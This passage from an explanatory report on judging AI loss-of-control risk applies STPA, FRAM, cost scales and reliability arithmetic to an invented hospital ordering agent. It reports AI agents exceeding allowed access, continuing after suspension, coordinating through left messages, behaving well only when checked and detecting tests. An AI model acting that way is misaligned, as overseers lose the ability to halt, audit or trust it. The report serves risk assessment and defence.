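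The analyst then turns each hazard into a constraint. In the hospital example, once a pharmacist withdraws the authority to move stock, no agent, sub-agent or queued job may keep it. Carlucci and colleagues add two levels to each of their constraints, one for detecting and correcting the hazardous state if it occurs anyway, and one for recovering if it has already caused a loss. The hospital group would therefore also need a way to detect and block transfers issued after a suspension, and to trace and reverse any that went through.

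In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a map of who can give orders to whom and what information comes back. In the hospital case, it looks like this:

| Controller | What it controls | Orders it can give | Information it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | The agent | Suspend, resume, change limits | The agent's status on the screen |
| Agent | Supplier orders and the sub-agent | Place orders, assign transfers | Order confirmations, reports from the sub-agent |
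| Sub-agent | The stock system | Issue transfers | Confirmation of each transfer |

The pharmacist can reach the sub-agent only through the agent, so suspending the agent, which is the correct response, leaves nobody in charge of the sub-agent. The pharmacist's process model (STPA's term for what a controller believes about the thing it controls) is also wrong, because the pharmacist believes that all transfers have stopped. An analyst can find both problems from the map alone, but only if someone involved in the analysis knows that the sub-agent exists. Pharmacists may not know, so the people who configured the agent need to take part.

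The third step is to look for unsafe control actions. For every order on the map, the analyst considers four ways in which it could lead to a hazard. For the suspension, they are:

  • The pharmacist does not suspend the agent, although it is using wrong figures.

  • The pharmacist suspends the agent while it is working properly and a ward is waiting for an urgent delivery.

  • The pharmacist suspends the agent too late, after the medicines have left.

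  • The pharmacist lifts the suspension too soon, before anyone has corrected the figures.

The second item is easy to forget when people are worried about stopping an AI system. Stopping it can also harm patients, so the group needs a fallback.

None of the four describes what happened, because the pharmacist acted correctly and in time. The analyst therefore also has to examine the sub-agent's orders, where the unsafe action is a transfer issued after the suspension. Carlucci and colleagues list a close equivalent, in which a coding agent writes code after an engineer has told it to stop.

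The last step is to write loss scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could come about, or how a correct order could fail to take effect. Analysts look for four kinds of explanation: the controller makes a bad decision despite good information, the information is wrong or late, the order does not get through, or it gets through and the system does not respond as expected. Carlucci and colleagues' catalogue of 35 general scenarios contains several that fit the hospital case:

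  • The sub-agent uses a credential that the stock system issued before the suspension and still accepts.

  • The sub-agent is a separate process that continues to run after the agent stops.

  • The screen gives accurate information about the wrong thing, because it shows the agent's status instead of the movement of stock.

• The suspension interrupts a transfer after the system has deducted the medicine from one hospital's stock but before it has added it to another's.

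The scenarios need different remedies. Cancelling credentials at the stock system would deal with the first, and probably the second too, since a process without access can't move anything. Somebody would still have to find the half-finished transfer and correct it by hand. A better screen would not stop any transfers, but it would let the pharmacist know to telephone somebody.

### What older methods miss, and what they do well

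Carlucci and colleagues considered and set aside five better-known methods, the kind many safety engineers would start with. The table gives their objections and, in the last column, a use each method would still have in the hospital case.

| Method | What the analyst does | Objection for loss of control | Use in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | Starts with an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it | Traces harm to failed parts and needs a clearly defined event | Showing that two safeguards depend on the same login service |
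| Event tree analysis | Starts with an initial event and follows what happens as each safeguard works or fails | Gradual loss of control may have no identifiable first event | Working out what follows if the suspension fails and a transfer limit fails too |
| Bow-tie diagram | Puts the event in the middle, with causes and preventive safeguards on one side, consequences and mitigation on the other | The same as for fault and event trees | Explaining the plan to managers on one page |
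| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | Goes through the parts one by one, asking how each could fail and with what effect | Is less suited to harm that arises from how parts interact | Checking barcode scanners, fridges and network links |
| Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) | Goes through a process with guide words such as "more", "less" and "late" to find departures from the design | Assumes clear steps and a clear purpose, and no adversary | Asking what happens if an order is too large or arrives late |

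Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that traditional methods have worked particularly well where broken parts cause accidents, most behaviour is predictable and the system does not learn. Much of a hospital's medicine supply still fits this description. For example, a failed fridge can ruin stock even when no AI agent is involved.

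The objections apply more to how analysts find scenarios than to how they record them. An analyst who already knows that the sub-agent keeps its access can easily draw a fault tree with "transfers continue after suspension" at the top and "sub-agent still running" and "credential still valid" underneath. But an analyst who checks each part for failures might never identify this scenario, because nothing has broken. Fault trees also support probability calculations, which the section on likelihood discusses. HAZOP's guide words are fairly similar to STPA's four ways in which an order can be unsafe, so an experienced HAZOP team might well find the same fault.

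There is little evidence that STPA works better than other methods on AI systems. Barrett and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Simon Mylius applied it to an AI coding agent and found that it can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. FMEA and HAZOP are also structured, so this finding does not show that STPA is better than either. Barrett and colleagues did not compare STPA with other methods and do not claim that theirs is the best. A hospital whose staff already know FMEA could reasonably keep using it for equipment and use STPA where people and agents give one another orders.

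### Three methods applied to an AI developer

In the most extensive of these analyses, from June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues examined a generic AI developer that lets an AI coding agent work on the company's software and infrastructure. They count control as lost when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

They had no inside access and relied on public material, including the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, developers' published reports on their models, and legislation from California and the EU. From these they wrote a concept of operations, a document that sets out who controls what and how they know whether it is working. Developers don't publish one.

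#### Gaps in responsibility

One of the three methods Carlucci and colleagues applied to it was System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which is meant for checking a concept of operations before anyone knows the details of the system. Analysts check whether each control loop is complete, whether somebody holds each responsibility and whether the controllers coordinate. Where the public sources omitted something, the researchers recorded a gap instead of guessing. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies.

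The sources covered access controls, monitoring and code review at length, and the questions were mostly about whether these controls were adequate. For example, where the sources gave a figure, a person looked at suspicious activity about 30 minutes after the interaction ended. Some agents work alone for hours or a whole day, so a harmful step may happen long before anyone looks.

The sources were much less clear about who was in charge. They named nobody responsible for maintaining the policy on what the agent may access, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting a model, or reporting incidents to the regulator. They described restrictions on the agent's commands and environment but did not say who wrote them. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so a long series of small exceptions could weaken the restrictions without anyone considering the total effect.

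Carlucci and colleagues also found an imbalance in who can expand or reduce a company's use of a model. A senior safety officer may authorise temporary internal use before a full audit is complete, but the researchers found nobody named in the sources with matching authority to reduce the model's use. Their own list of controls, however, lets the same officer restrict deployment when making decisions about scaling. No named person seems able to pull back a model already in use, which is the kind of decision that OpenAI's staff faced on 27 June. A hospital group can easily check for this problem by trying to name, for everyone who can extend the agent's permissions, somebody who can withdraw them, including at night.

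#### A stop command that comes too late

For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues drew a simple control structure with a safety oversight team, a software engineer and the agent, all acting on the company's code. One of the unsafe control actions they found was a shutdown command that the oversight team sends after the agent has already produced something harmful.

They gave two main explanations. The team might recognise the danger but have to wait too long for approval, or the warning might sit in a queue before it reaches the team. In either case the shutdown command itself works, and making the model better behaved would not get the command issued any sooner. Their catalogue also includes a case in which automated systems are already using the harmful output, so stopping the agent no longer stops the damage.

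The analysis predates OpenAI's July 2026 incident, in which responders took hours to begin stopping the agents. The incident shows that the delay is a practical problem, but not which explanation was right.

#### Four ways in which safeguards weaken

The remaining method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), covers harm that builds up through ordinary work. Analysts divide the work into functions, such as writing code, reviewing it and monitoring the agent, and ask what happens if several vary at once, each within acceptable limits. Carlucci and colleagues identified four patterns.

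In the first, which they call correlated control drift, staff grant more and more exceptions to permission rules and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, while the agents produce more code and the number of reviewers stays the same. Each decision is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures, so several safeguards weaken together. An organisation that relies on one safeguard to catch what another misses may find that both now miss the same things.

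Replacing the model can have a similar effect immediately, because the new model behaves differently while the monitoring is still based on the old model's behavior. This could easily happen to a deployer whose supplier updates a model without much notice.

A slower problem is that the agent's work becomes the standard by which people judge it. A coding agent reads code, tests and documentation that agents wrote earlier, so any consistent error ends up in the tests that ought to reveal it. In the hospital group, the agent's past orders would become the record of normal consumption, so an agent that had ordered too little for a year would appear to be ordering the right amount.

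In the last pattern, reviewers receive the agent's code with its explanation and tend to check that the two match instead of forming an independent view. More time would not solve this, because even a careful reviewer starts from the agent's account. A pharmacist could avoid the problem by looking at a proposed transfer and the stock figures before reading the agent's reasons.

Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking figures that would reveal such changes, including the number and age of exceptions to permissions and the time between an alert and an intervention. An ordinary deployer can track these because it can see its own records.

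#### How far the findings go

The gaps STECA revealed are in what developers publish. A company may well have someone who can pause a model but not have said so publicly. The FRAM results are less certain still, because the method is meant for observing how people actually work, and Carlucci and colleagues could study only descriptions of how the work is supposed to be done. They have not confirmed that any of the four patterns occurs at a real developer. FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best in imperfect conditions, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

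Judgement affects all three methods. Other analysts might draw the system's boundaries differently or define other losses, and would then find different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues also used language models to generate about 250 loss scenarios and group them into the general scenarios in the catalogue. They checked the output themselves but describe the result as a set of candidates that may be incomplete.

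The study deliberately does not rank the hazards. Ranking requires data on how often things go wrong and how much harm follows, and the study argues that estimates from public documents would look more precise than they were. This is sensible for a study of a generic company, but a safety committee with limited time can't act on dozens of unranked findings. It has to set priorities using its own incident history and staffing records.

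### Comparison with other case studies

Barrett and colleagues used STPA to produce a table of AI-related causes of loss of control, which analysts can use as prompts when they write loss scenarios. They demonstrated it on a fictional intelligence agency whose AI agent reads chat messages and flags possible bomb threats.

Several of the scenarios depend on what the agent is trying to do. In one, the agent predicts which of its decisions staff will check and follows instructions only in those cases, so the checks make it look more reliable than it is. In another, staff tell the agent to flag every message containing a certain term. It works out that this would bury them in false alarms and ignores the instruction. When staff force it to comply, they become more likely to miss a real threat. The second scenario shows that regaining control does not always reduce harm. Similarly, if the hospital's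 sub-agent were correcting an error in the pharmacist's figures, stopping it could leave a ward short of medicine.

Carlucci and colleagues pay more attention to the organisation around the agent, including who holds authority and how long decisions take. Their catalogue also includes some adversarial behaviour, such as false feedback and evasive action just before a shutdown. The studies also differ on delegation. Barrett and colleagues limited their table to people who directly control a system containing AI, and left interactions between several agents for later work. A hospital that used only that table might therefore miss the sub-agent, while the catalogue from the 2026 study has entries for surviving processes and old credentials.

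Mylius's coding-agent study is closer to the 2026 analysis, but it focused on loss of sensitive information through backdoors (hidden ways into a system) that the agent inserted. Carlucci and colleagues extended that work to loss of control over a company's code and infrastructure.

Barrett and colleagues report that their framework was straightforward to apply, but they applied it to a case they had made up, so their experience is little evidence of how a hospital's own staff would manage. The 2025 and 2026 papers also share an author, Sean Fillingham, so they are not fully independent support for the method. None of the three case studies followed a real deployment to check the analysis against what went wrong. A fairer trial would have one team analyse a real system with STPA and another analyse it with FMEA or HAZOP, then compare both lists of failures with the following year's incidents.

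## How can the severity of a loss of control be judged?

A safety committee needs to know which scenarios would do the most harm before it can prioritize them. Consequence analysis estimates the harm from one chain of events at a time, so two scenarios with the same agent can differ greatly in severity.

### Tracing the harm

The analyst starts with direct harm, which is the harm the system's own actions cause before anything else goes wrong. In the hospital case, a hospital loses medicines it needs. The severity depends heavily on which medicines they are, because a ward can often replace a painkiller but may have no substitute for a cancer drug.

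The next step is to follow the harm into the services that depend on the first one. *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020), a guide to protecting infrastructure from sabotage, suggests looking for chokepoints, such as the pipeline that supplies a gas-fired power station, and for technology that an organisation uses everywhere. Buying the same control device for every site simplifies the work of a utility's technicians, but if all the devices fail together, the utility may not have enough people to repair them. The hospital group has a similar weakness because one agent serves all five hospitals. If the agent fails, a hospital that would normally lend stock to its neighbour may be short too.

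The third factor is duration, or persistence. Stix and colleagues divide it into how hard it is to prevent further unintended actions by the AI system and how hard it is to interrupt the harmful process it has already started. Cancelling the sub-agent's credentials would stop new transfers but would not turn round a van that has already left. Harm also seldom grows at a steady rate. A hospital with some stock in reserve may notice nothing at first and then have to postpone many treatments at once, so the analyst should work out when each hospital would run out of stock.

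The response can also do harm, since switching off the ordering agent stops the orders it was getting right. In the best case of one scenario that Stix and colleagues costed, people shut down a "production web" of AI systems, which leads to decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. An analyst should estimate the harm from the response separately, because whoever decides whether to stop the system will need to compare it with the harm from waiting.

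Finally, the analyst lists what nobody can restore. Deaths come first, then losses such as spoiled medicines and data without a backup. Confidence in a system can also be hard to restore. Freeman and colleagues give their highest mark for lost confidence to cases where the owner can restore a system but isn't sure of its integrity. The hospital group could recover every box of medicine and still have to count its stock by hand because nobody trusted the records.

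### Apollo Research's cost estimates

Stix and colleagues found 40 scenarios in the literature and compared the 12 concrete ones in monetary terms. For six of these, they found an existing estimate for the same or a very similar event, and they made their own rough calculations for the other six.

They used economic cost to represent both severity and persistence. They argue that a disaster usually costs more if it affects more people or affects them more seriously. They also argue that harm that is harder to interrupt lasts longer and therefore costs more, citing evidence from blackouts, heatwaves and recessions.

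The costs differ so much that Stix and colleagues converted them to a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log10(dollars) / log10(5.5 × 10^14)

An event that costs $1 scores 0 and one that costs $550 trillion scores 100. Each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points. The table shows the scores for their estimates.

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Basis of the estimate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
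| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | Average of the world's total wealth and an older estimate that valued a life at $50,000 | 100 |
| Pandemic that kills 25–35% of humanity | $120 trillion | $50,000 for each death | 96 |
| Shutdown of the production web | $16.7 trillion | First three years of the Great Depression, scaled to today's economy | 90 |
| Release of several biological weapons | $14.4 trillion | Two estimates for COVID-19 | 89 |
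| Security AI that locks administrators out of US infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | Two hurricanes, as if each had hit the whole country | 89 |
| Military AI that starts a conflict with China | $5.5 trillion | Two forecasts for a conflict over Taiwan | 86 |
| Grid AI that causes blackouts in the US and EU | $2.26 trillion | 5–15% of electricity demand unmet for three months | 84 |
| Email assistant that makes people anxious and distrustful | $6.32 billion a year | Medical costs if anxiety disorders rose by one percentage point among US adults | 66 |
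| AI that steals money by hacking | $3 billion | The scenario's phrase "billions of dollars" | 64 |

Stix and colleagues put the border between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion. They started from the US Department of Homeland Security's *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011), which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of $1 billion or more, and adjusted that figure for inflation. Since log10(1.4 × 10^9) is about 9.146 and log10(5.5 × 10^14) is about 14.740, the border has a score of 100 × 9.146 / 14.740, or 62.

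Stix and colleagues give the range of their estimates as $30 billion to $550 trillion, but their appendix includes two estimates below $30 billion, shown at the bottom of the table. Both are above the $1.4 billion border, so none of the 12 scenarios falls below it.

An ordinary organisation will therefore find no comparable case on the scale. Even Knight Capital's loss of $460 million, enormous for one broker, scores 59 and is classed as a "deviation". That label does not indicate whether an organisation can survive the event or how many of its patients or customers would be hurt.

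### Problems with using money

Stix and colleagues infer from the empty part of the scale that "loss of control" does not cover events below the national threshold. This reasonably describes how writers use the term. But the reviewed works mostly discuss the dangers of future, more capable AI, and people who write about those dangers tend to describe catastrophes, so the absence of small scenarios is not evidence that small events are rare or unimportant.

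A more serious problem is that each scenario's persistence score equals its severity score. Stix and colleagues found persistence too difficult to estimate separately and considered the two nearly equivalent for these 12 scenarios. Every point on their chart therefore lies on the diagonal, so the second axis adds no information. The chart cannot show an event like Knight's, which did great damage but lasted only 45 minutes, or a minor fault that takes months to remove.

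Some of the estimates also leave out much of the harm's duration, which persistence is supposed to measure. The production web scenario causes decades of dislocation, but its cost estimate covers only three years. In the email assistant scenario, people need years to notice what the assistant is doing, but the estimate covers only one. Stix and colleagues call both estimates conservative. Correcting them would mainly raise the scores of the most persistent scenarios, which suggests that severity and persistence are less equivalent than the chart implies.

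Converting deaths into money is also a poor way to measure severity, because the result depends on the value assigned to each life. Some of these estimates use $50,000 per life, a figure from a 2004 book by Richard Posner, while the US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million in its analyses. It would take 28,000 deaths to reach the national threshold of $1.4 billion at the lower value, but only 99 at the higher one. Stix and colleagues used the lower value only for extinction and a pandemic with billions of deaths, so the choice doesn't affect how they classified their own scenarios. But with that value, their method would put an accident that killed a thousand people at $50 million, well within the "deviation" category.

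The Department of Homeland Security avoided this problem by refusing to put a dollar value on deaths. It used separate thresholds, so an accidental dam failure or a cyberattack with physical effects counted as a national-level event if it killed one person, and the cyberattack also counted if it cost $100 million. Stix and colleagues chose the highest of the department's economic thresholds. That choice keeps minor incidents out of the higher categories, but the figure was meant for damage to data, and they apply it to events that kill people.

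The department estimated six kinds of harm: deaths, injuries and illnesses, direct economic costs, social displacement, psychological distress and environmental damage. It reported them separately because it considered a combined measure infeasible, and left officials to decide how to weight them. It also gave low and high estimates alongside its best estimate. The scale of 0 to 100 makes this uncertainty easy to overlook. The estimates for the AI that locks out administrators run from $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion, and this twentyfold difference is only nine points on the scale.

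Stix and colleagues acknowledge that money may not be the perfect measure of severity, and suggest that future work could instead score the harm to each person's health or measure wellbeing. Their estimates are good enough for a policymaker to see that a lost database and a pandemic belong in different categories.

### Starting from the consequences

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research laboratory, developed Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE) to protect power grids and other critical infrastructure from sabotage. The method starts with the damage an organisation could not tolerate and at first sets aside the likelihood of an attack. The laboratory was still promoting CCE in July 2025, when *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025) described its goal as identifying an organisation's most essential processes.

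The laboratory sets likelihood aside mainly because of the kind of attacker it has in mind. Idaho National Laboratory's fact sheet *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering* (2021) assumes that if a skilled and determined adversary targets a network, the network "can and will be penetrated". According to an earlier outline of the method, routine security measures only repel attackers who have no particular target. The outline adds that engineers designed control systems with ordinary failures in mind, while an intelligent attacker adapts and can make equipment do things its designers never intended. Past failure rates are therefore a poor guide to what such an attacker will do.

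Most organisations also have limited resources, and utilities already prepare for common problems such as storms. The laboratory therefore advises them to identify the worst events instead, for example a power loss of more than two days for a large section of their customers.

The team still considers feasibility. It first agrees on which events are in scope, such as any outage in the company's transmission system that costs more than $1 million to repair. It then lists possible events, drawing on human errors, engineering failures and natural disasters as well as attacks, and removes any that nobody could cause through a computer system. When scoring the rest, it assumes that the attacker already has access, knowledge and resources. It waits until a later phase to work out exactly what an attacker would need to know and do.

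The team gives each event 0, 1, 3 or 5 points on six criteria and multiplies the points by weights that reflect the organisation's priorities. Freeman and colleagues demonstrate this method with an accident at a new power plant. A power interruption disabled the control system, two back-up oil pumps failed to start and a steam turbine coasted to a stop without lubrication. Repairs cost $12 million and lost income came to $30 million.

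| Criterion | Weight | What earns 5 points | Points for the turbine | Weighted points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area affected | 3 | A very large loss of demand or supply | 1 | 3 |
| Duration | 3 | Five days or more without full service, or a supply outage of over a month | 5 | 15 |
| Breadth of the attack | 3 | Many parts of the system affected, with no known recovery time | 3 | 9 |
| Confidence in the restored system | 2 | The owner can restore it but doesn't trust the result | 3 | 6 |
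| Safety | 2 | A definite risk that may include loss of life | 1 | 2 |
| Cost | 1 | A liquidity crisis and possible bankruptcy | 3 | 3 |

The total is 38 out of a possible 70, or 54%. Managers then review the events with the highest scores and decide whether to commit resources to them.

This suits an ordinary organisation better than a scale in absolute dollars, because the cost criterion depends on its size. A loss that one utility can easily absorb may take a smaller one years to recover from. Duration and breadth have their own scores, so the team can see why an event ranks highly. A hospital group would have to rewrite the thresholds, perhaps counting hospitals instead of megawatts, but could keep most of the criteria.

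A hospital's list should include every scenario that could plausibly kill a patient, whatever the scenario's total score, because the total can understate the severity of a death. Under the example weights, an event that kills someone but has no other effect scores 10 out of 70, or 14%, while a long outage that hurts nobody scores 21%. Raising the safety weight to 3, the usual maximum, brings the fatal event up to only 20%. The safety criterion also excludes problems that stem from extended outages, and those problems could be the main harm in a hospital.

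The scores also depend on who gives them. Freeman and colleagues advise teams to discuss outlying scores, and to change the criteria or weights if all the events come out too similar. Such changes are sensible while a team is still learning the method, but they also allow people to adjust the weights until their preferred scenario ranks first. The guide requires teams to record their reasons, which makes this easier to spot. A team that lacks information on one criterion can leave it out and recalculate the percentage. Doing so hardly changes the result in the turbine example, but Freeman and colleagues warn that each omission makes the score less valid.

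Ranking consequences does not reduce them. Peterson (2021), in *Consequence and INL's CCE*, liked much of the method but was disappointed that it was "not primarily a consequence reduction methodology". The guide does tell teams in the final phase to try to make the physical damage impossible by changing the engineering or processes, and to rely on detection only if they can't, so the complaint may be about emphasis. For an AI agent, an equivalent change would be a stock system that blocks the release of a hospital's last supply of an urgent medicine, whichever agent requests it.

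The assumption of a skilled attacker needs adapting for loss of control. In an adversarial scenario, the assessor can reasonably assume that the agent will use every permission it has and choose its moment well. In an accidental scenario, this assumption would exaggerate the harm, because a sub-agent that repeats a mistaken transfer isn't looking for the worst time to do it. In both cases, the assessor should suppose that the safeguard has failed before asking how bad the result would be. The organisation considers likelihood later, when it decides what to do about each scenario.

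### The hospital case: estimating the cost

The hospital group's assessors suppose that the suspension has failed and the sub-agent is still moving stock, and they describe three outcomes. In the mildest, staff block the transfers early and one hospital runs short. In the second, the shortage spreads as other hospitals try to help. In the third, staff can no longer rely on the stock records, and shortages continue while they count what is left. The assessors estimate the number of postponed treatments and assume that each costs $5,000, though all the figures are invented.

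| Outcome | Postponed treatments | Cost at $5,000 each | Score on Stix and colleagues' scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital runs short | 50 | $0.25 million | 37 |
| The shortage spreads | 200 | $1 million | 41 |
| Stock records are unreliable | 600 | $3 million | 44 |

The scale does not help in choosing between the three outcomes, which are all deviations. The worst costs 12 times as much as the mildest but scores only seven points more. It would take 280,000 postponed treatments to reach the national threshold.

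Three estimates are still better than one, because they show how much the outcome depends on when somebody intervenes. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends that assessors document their assumptions and, when there is little historical data, estimate severity in broad bands, such as one for each tenfold increase. The advice on assumptions fits the hospital better than the advice on bands, because a band from $1 million to $10 million would contain both the second and third outcomes, although the third affects three times as many patients.

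The sum omits a good deal:

• **Deaths and lasting injuries.** If the assessors used the Department of Transportation's value, one death would add $14.2 million, almost five times the cost of the worst outcome. If they valued a death at $50,000, it would count the same as ten postponed treatments. They should report deaths separately.

  • **Differences between treatments.** A patient waiting for a cataract operation and one waiting for chemotherapy both count as $5,000.

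  • **Patients treated on time with a worse medicine.** They don't appear in the count at all.

  • **The response.** Staff have to work extra hours, buy emergency supplies and order by hand, which brings mistakes of its own.

  • **Harm to other organisations.** If the group buys up a scarce medicine, hospitals outside it may run short.

  • **Persistence.** A total of $1 million doesn't show whether staff could have stopped the transfers in an hour or needed a week.

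  • **Distress, lost trust and legal penalties.** Some laws have their own thresholds for serious harm, which a later section covers.

The sum may also be too high in one respect, because many postponed treatments will go ahead later and the hospital may recover part of the money. Before anyone uses the $5,000 in a decision, the assessors need to write down whether it stands for lost income, extra work or harm to the patient.

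## How can likelihood be judged when there is so little history?

Insurers can estimate how often houses burn down because they have records of many fires in similar houses. Nobody has comparable records for AI agents. Organisations have used them for only a few years, often replace the underlying models and rarely disclose failures. Assessors therefore have to estimate likelihood from tests, the reliability of individual safeguards or expert opinion.

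### Clean test runs

The simplest method is to run the system many times and count the failures. Suppose an agent fails with probability p in each run, independently of the other runs. Its chance of getting through n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the bound is 0.3%, so an organisation that uses the agent a thousand times a day could still see three failures a day. An agent with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a one in 20 chance of passing the test without a failure. This does not mean that the true rate is 95% likely to be below the bound.

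The same rule gives the amount of testing a claim requires. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, an organisation needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. Wisakanto and colleagues mention aviation requirements that limit catastrophic failures to less than one in a billion flight hours. Testing alone would take three billion failure-free hours, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft, so engineers have to calculate such figures from the reliability of the parts.

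The rule also assumes that the runs are independent, that they resemble real use and that the testers notice every failure. The last assumption failed at Anthropic, which searched 141,006 evaluation runs and first found six in which a model had reached a real organisation's systems. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a later assessment that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January 2026.

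Even with a complete count, the rate depends on what the assessor treats as one incident and what they divide by. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. But four of the six affected the same organisation, and counting three incidents instead gives 1 in 47,000. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic eventually searched roughly 481 million transcripts to find the four incidents, which would be 1 in 120 million. In most of those transcripts, the model presumably had no route to anyone else's network. The best denominator would be the number of runs in which the failure was possible, but Anthropic's first attempt to identify those runs was incomplete.

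A model may also behave differently in tests than in real use because it can tell them apart. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that testers struggle with models that detect and adapt to testing, and that failing to elicit a behaviour does not prove a model is incapable of it. A thousand runs without a failure are therefore decent evidence about accidental failure under the tested conditions, but weak evidence about an agent that behaves well only when it expects someone to check. This evidence also applies only to the model, instructions and permissions tested, so a supplier's update can make much of it obsolete.

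### Ten failures in 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute's evaluation, described in the second section, is one of the few public cases where both the number of failures and the number of runs are known. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 4.0% to 14.6%. If the true rate were 4.0%, ten or more such runs would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 14.6%, ten or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time.

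That calculation treats the 122 runs as if they were all alike, but AISI tested seven models. The numbers it gives for two of them imply this breakdown:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The overall rate of 8.2% doesn't describe any of these models well. It would have been higher if AISI had given Mythos 5 more of the runs. The zero in the last row is also weak evidence, since by the rule of 3/n the true rate could still be about 7%.

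The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. Ten linked runs provide less information than ten independent ones, so the interval understates the real uncertainty.

A more basic limitation is that the interval covers only the chance variation AISI would see if it repeated the same experiment, with the same mix of models, the same hacking challenge, open internet access and the developers' cyber filters off. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI says it cannot yet say how likely the behaviour is in other contexts. A hospital's ordering agent could have a far lower rate, and no statistical formula can derive that rate from AISI's result.

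The result shows that such behaviour is possible without anyone asking for it. A deployer could learn more about its own risk by testing its agent with the permissions it will have in deployment. The tests should include tasks the agent cannot complete, because both AISI's incident and OpenAI's involved tasks that were impossible or appeared to be.

### Calculating from the safeguards

Analysts can use fault trees and event trees to estimate the likelihood of rare disasters from smaller failures that happen more often. In a fault tree, they multiply the probabilities of failures that must all occur. If any one of several failures would be enough, they add the probabilities, which is accurate when the probabilities are small. In an event tree, they start with how often the first event happens and multiply by the chance that each safeguard works or fails.

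In the hospital case, assume that the agent or its sub-agent makes one dangerous deviation a year. The group has extended the pharmacist's suspension to the sub-agent and capped the number of transfers, and the stock system now blocks the release of a hospital's last supply of an urgent medicine. Assume that each of these safeguards fails one time in ten. All the figures are invented.

| What happens | Calculation | How often |
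|---|---|---|
| The suspension works | 0.9 | About every 13 months |
| The suspension fails, but the cap works | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | Once in 11 years |
| Both fail, but the last-supply block works | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 | Once in 111 years |
| All three fail | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 | Once in 1,000 years |

This approach needs much less testing. By the rule of 3/n, about 30 trials without a failure are enough to show that one safeguard fails no more than one time in ten, so the group could test all three in about 90 trials. Showing directly that the three together fail no more than one time in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials.

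The starting figure of one deviation a year is harder to support. If the real figure is ten, every frequency in the table should be ten times higher. The group can improve this estimate from its own records by counting every transfer that somebody had to stop or reverse, including the harmless ones.

Wisakanto and colleagues object that nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates, as engineers can with a power network. The hospital's event tree partly avoids this problem because it divides up only the safeguards and treats the agent as a single source of deviations. But if the agent discovers a new way round the transfer cap, the cap's failure rate changes, and last year's tests would not show the change.

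### When safeguards fail together

Multiplying the three probabilities is correct only if the safeguards fail independently. In the hospital they might not, because the last-supply block uses the same wrong stock figures that caused the original problem with the agent. If the records show 200 boxes where there are 20, the system will not recognise the last supply. The pharmacist may see the same 200 on the screen and have no reason to suspend anything.

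A simple model of this assumes that a share β of each safeguard's failures comes from a cause that disables all of them at once. If each safeguard fails with probability q, the chance that all three fail is

P = βq + ((1 − β)q)^3

The first term is the shared cause. The second is the chance that all three fail separately. With q = 0.1 and one deviation a year, the results are:

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Yearly chance that three safeguards fail | With a fourth safeguard of the same kind |
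|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 508 | 1 in 912 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 93 | 1 in 99 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

Even if only one failure in a hundred has a common cause, the risk is almost double what it would be if the safeguards failed independently. At one in ten, it is nearly 11 times as high, and adding a fourth safeguard of the same kind barely reduces it. The group would do better to give one safeguard its own source of information, such as a weekly hand count of the urgent medicines.

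The formula is crude because a real cause may disable two safeguards and leave the third working. The hospital also won't know β, but it can still look for common causes by asking whether each pair of safeguards shares data, a login service, staff or a supplier. It should also consider whether the same pressures are gradually weakening several safeguards, as the section on finding failures described. In an adversarial scenario, β could be close to 1, because an agent trying to get past the safeguards would wait until they are all weak.

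### Asking experts

When tests and records provide too little evidence, assessors ask people for their judgement. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) accept that this may be necessary for rare and severe risks, but find that researchers have hardly explored when it works for advanced AI.

In structured expert elicitation, an organiser divides the problem into smaller questions and asks each expert privately for low, best and high estimates, with reasons. The experts then see one another's answers without names and may revise their own before the organiser combines them. The privacy keeps experts from deferring to the most senior person in the group.

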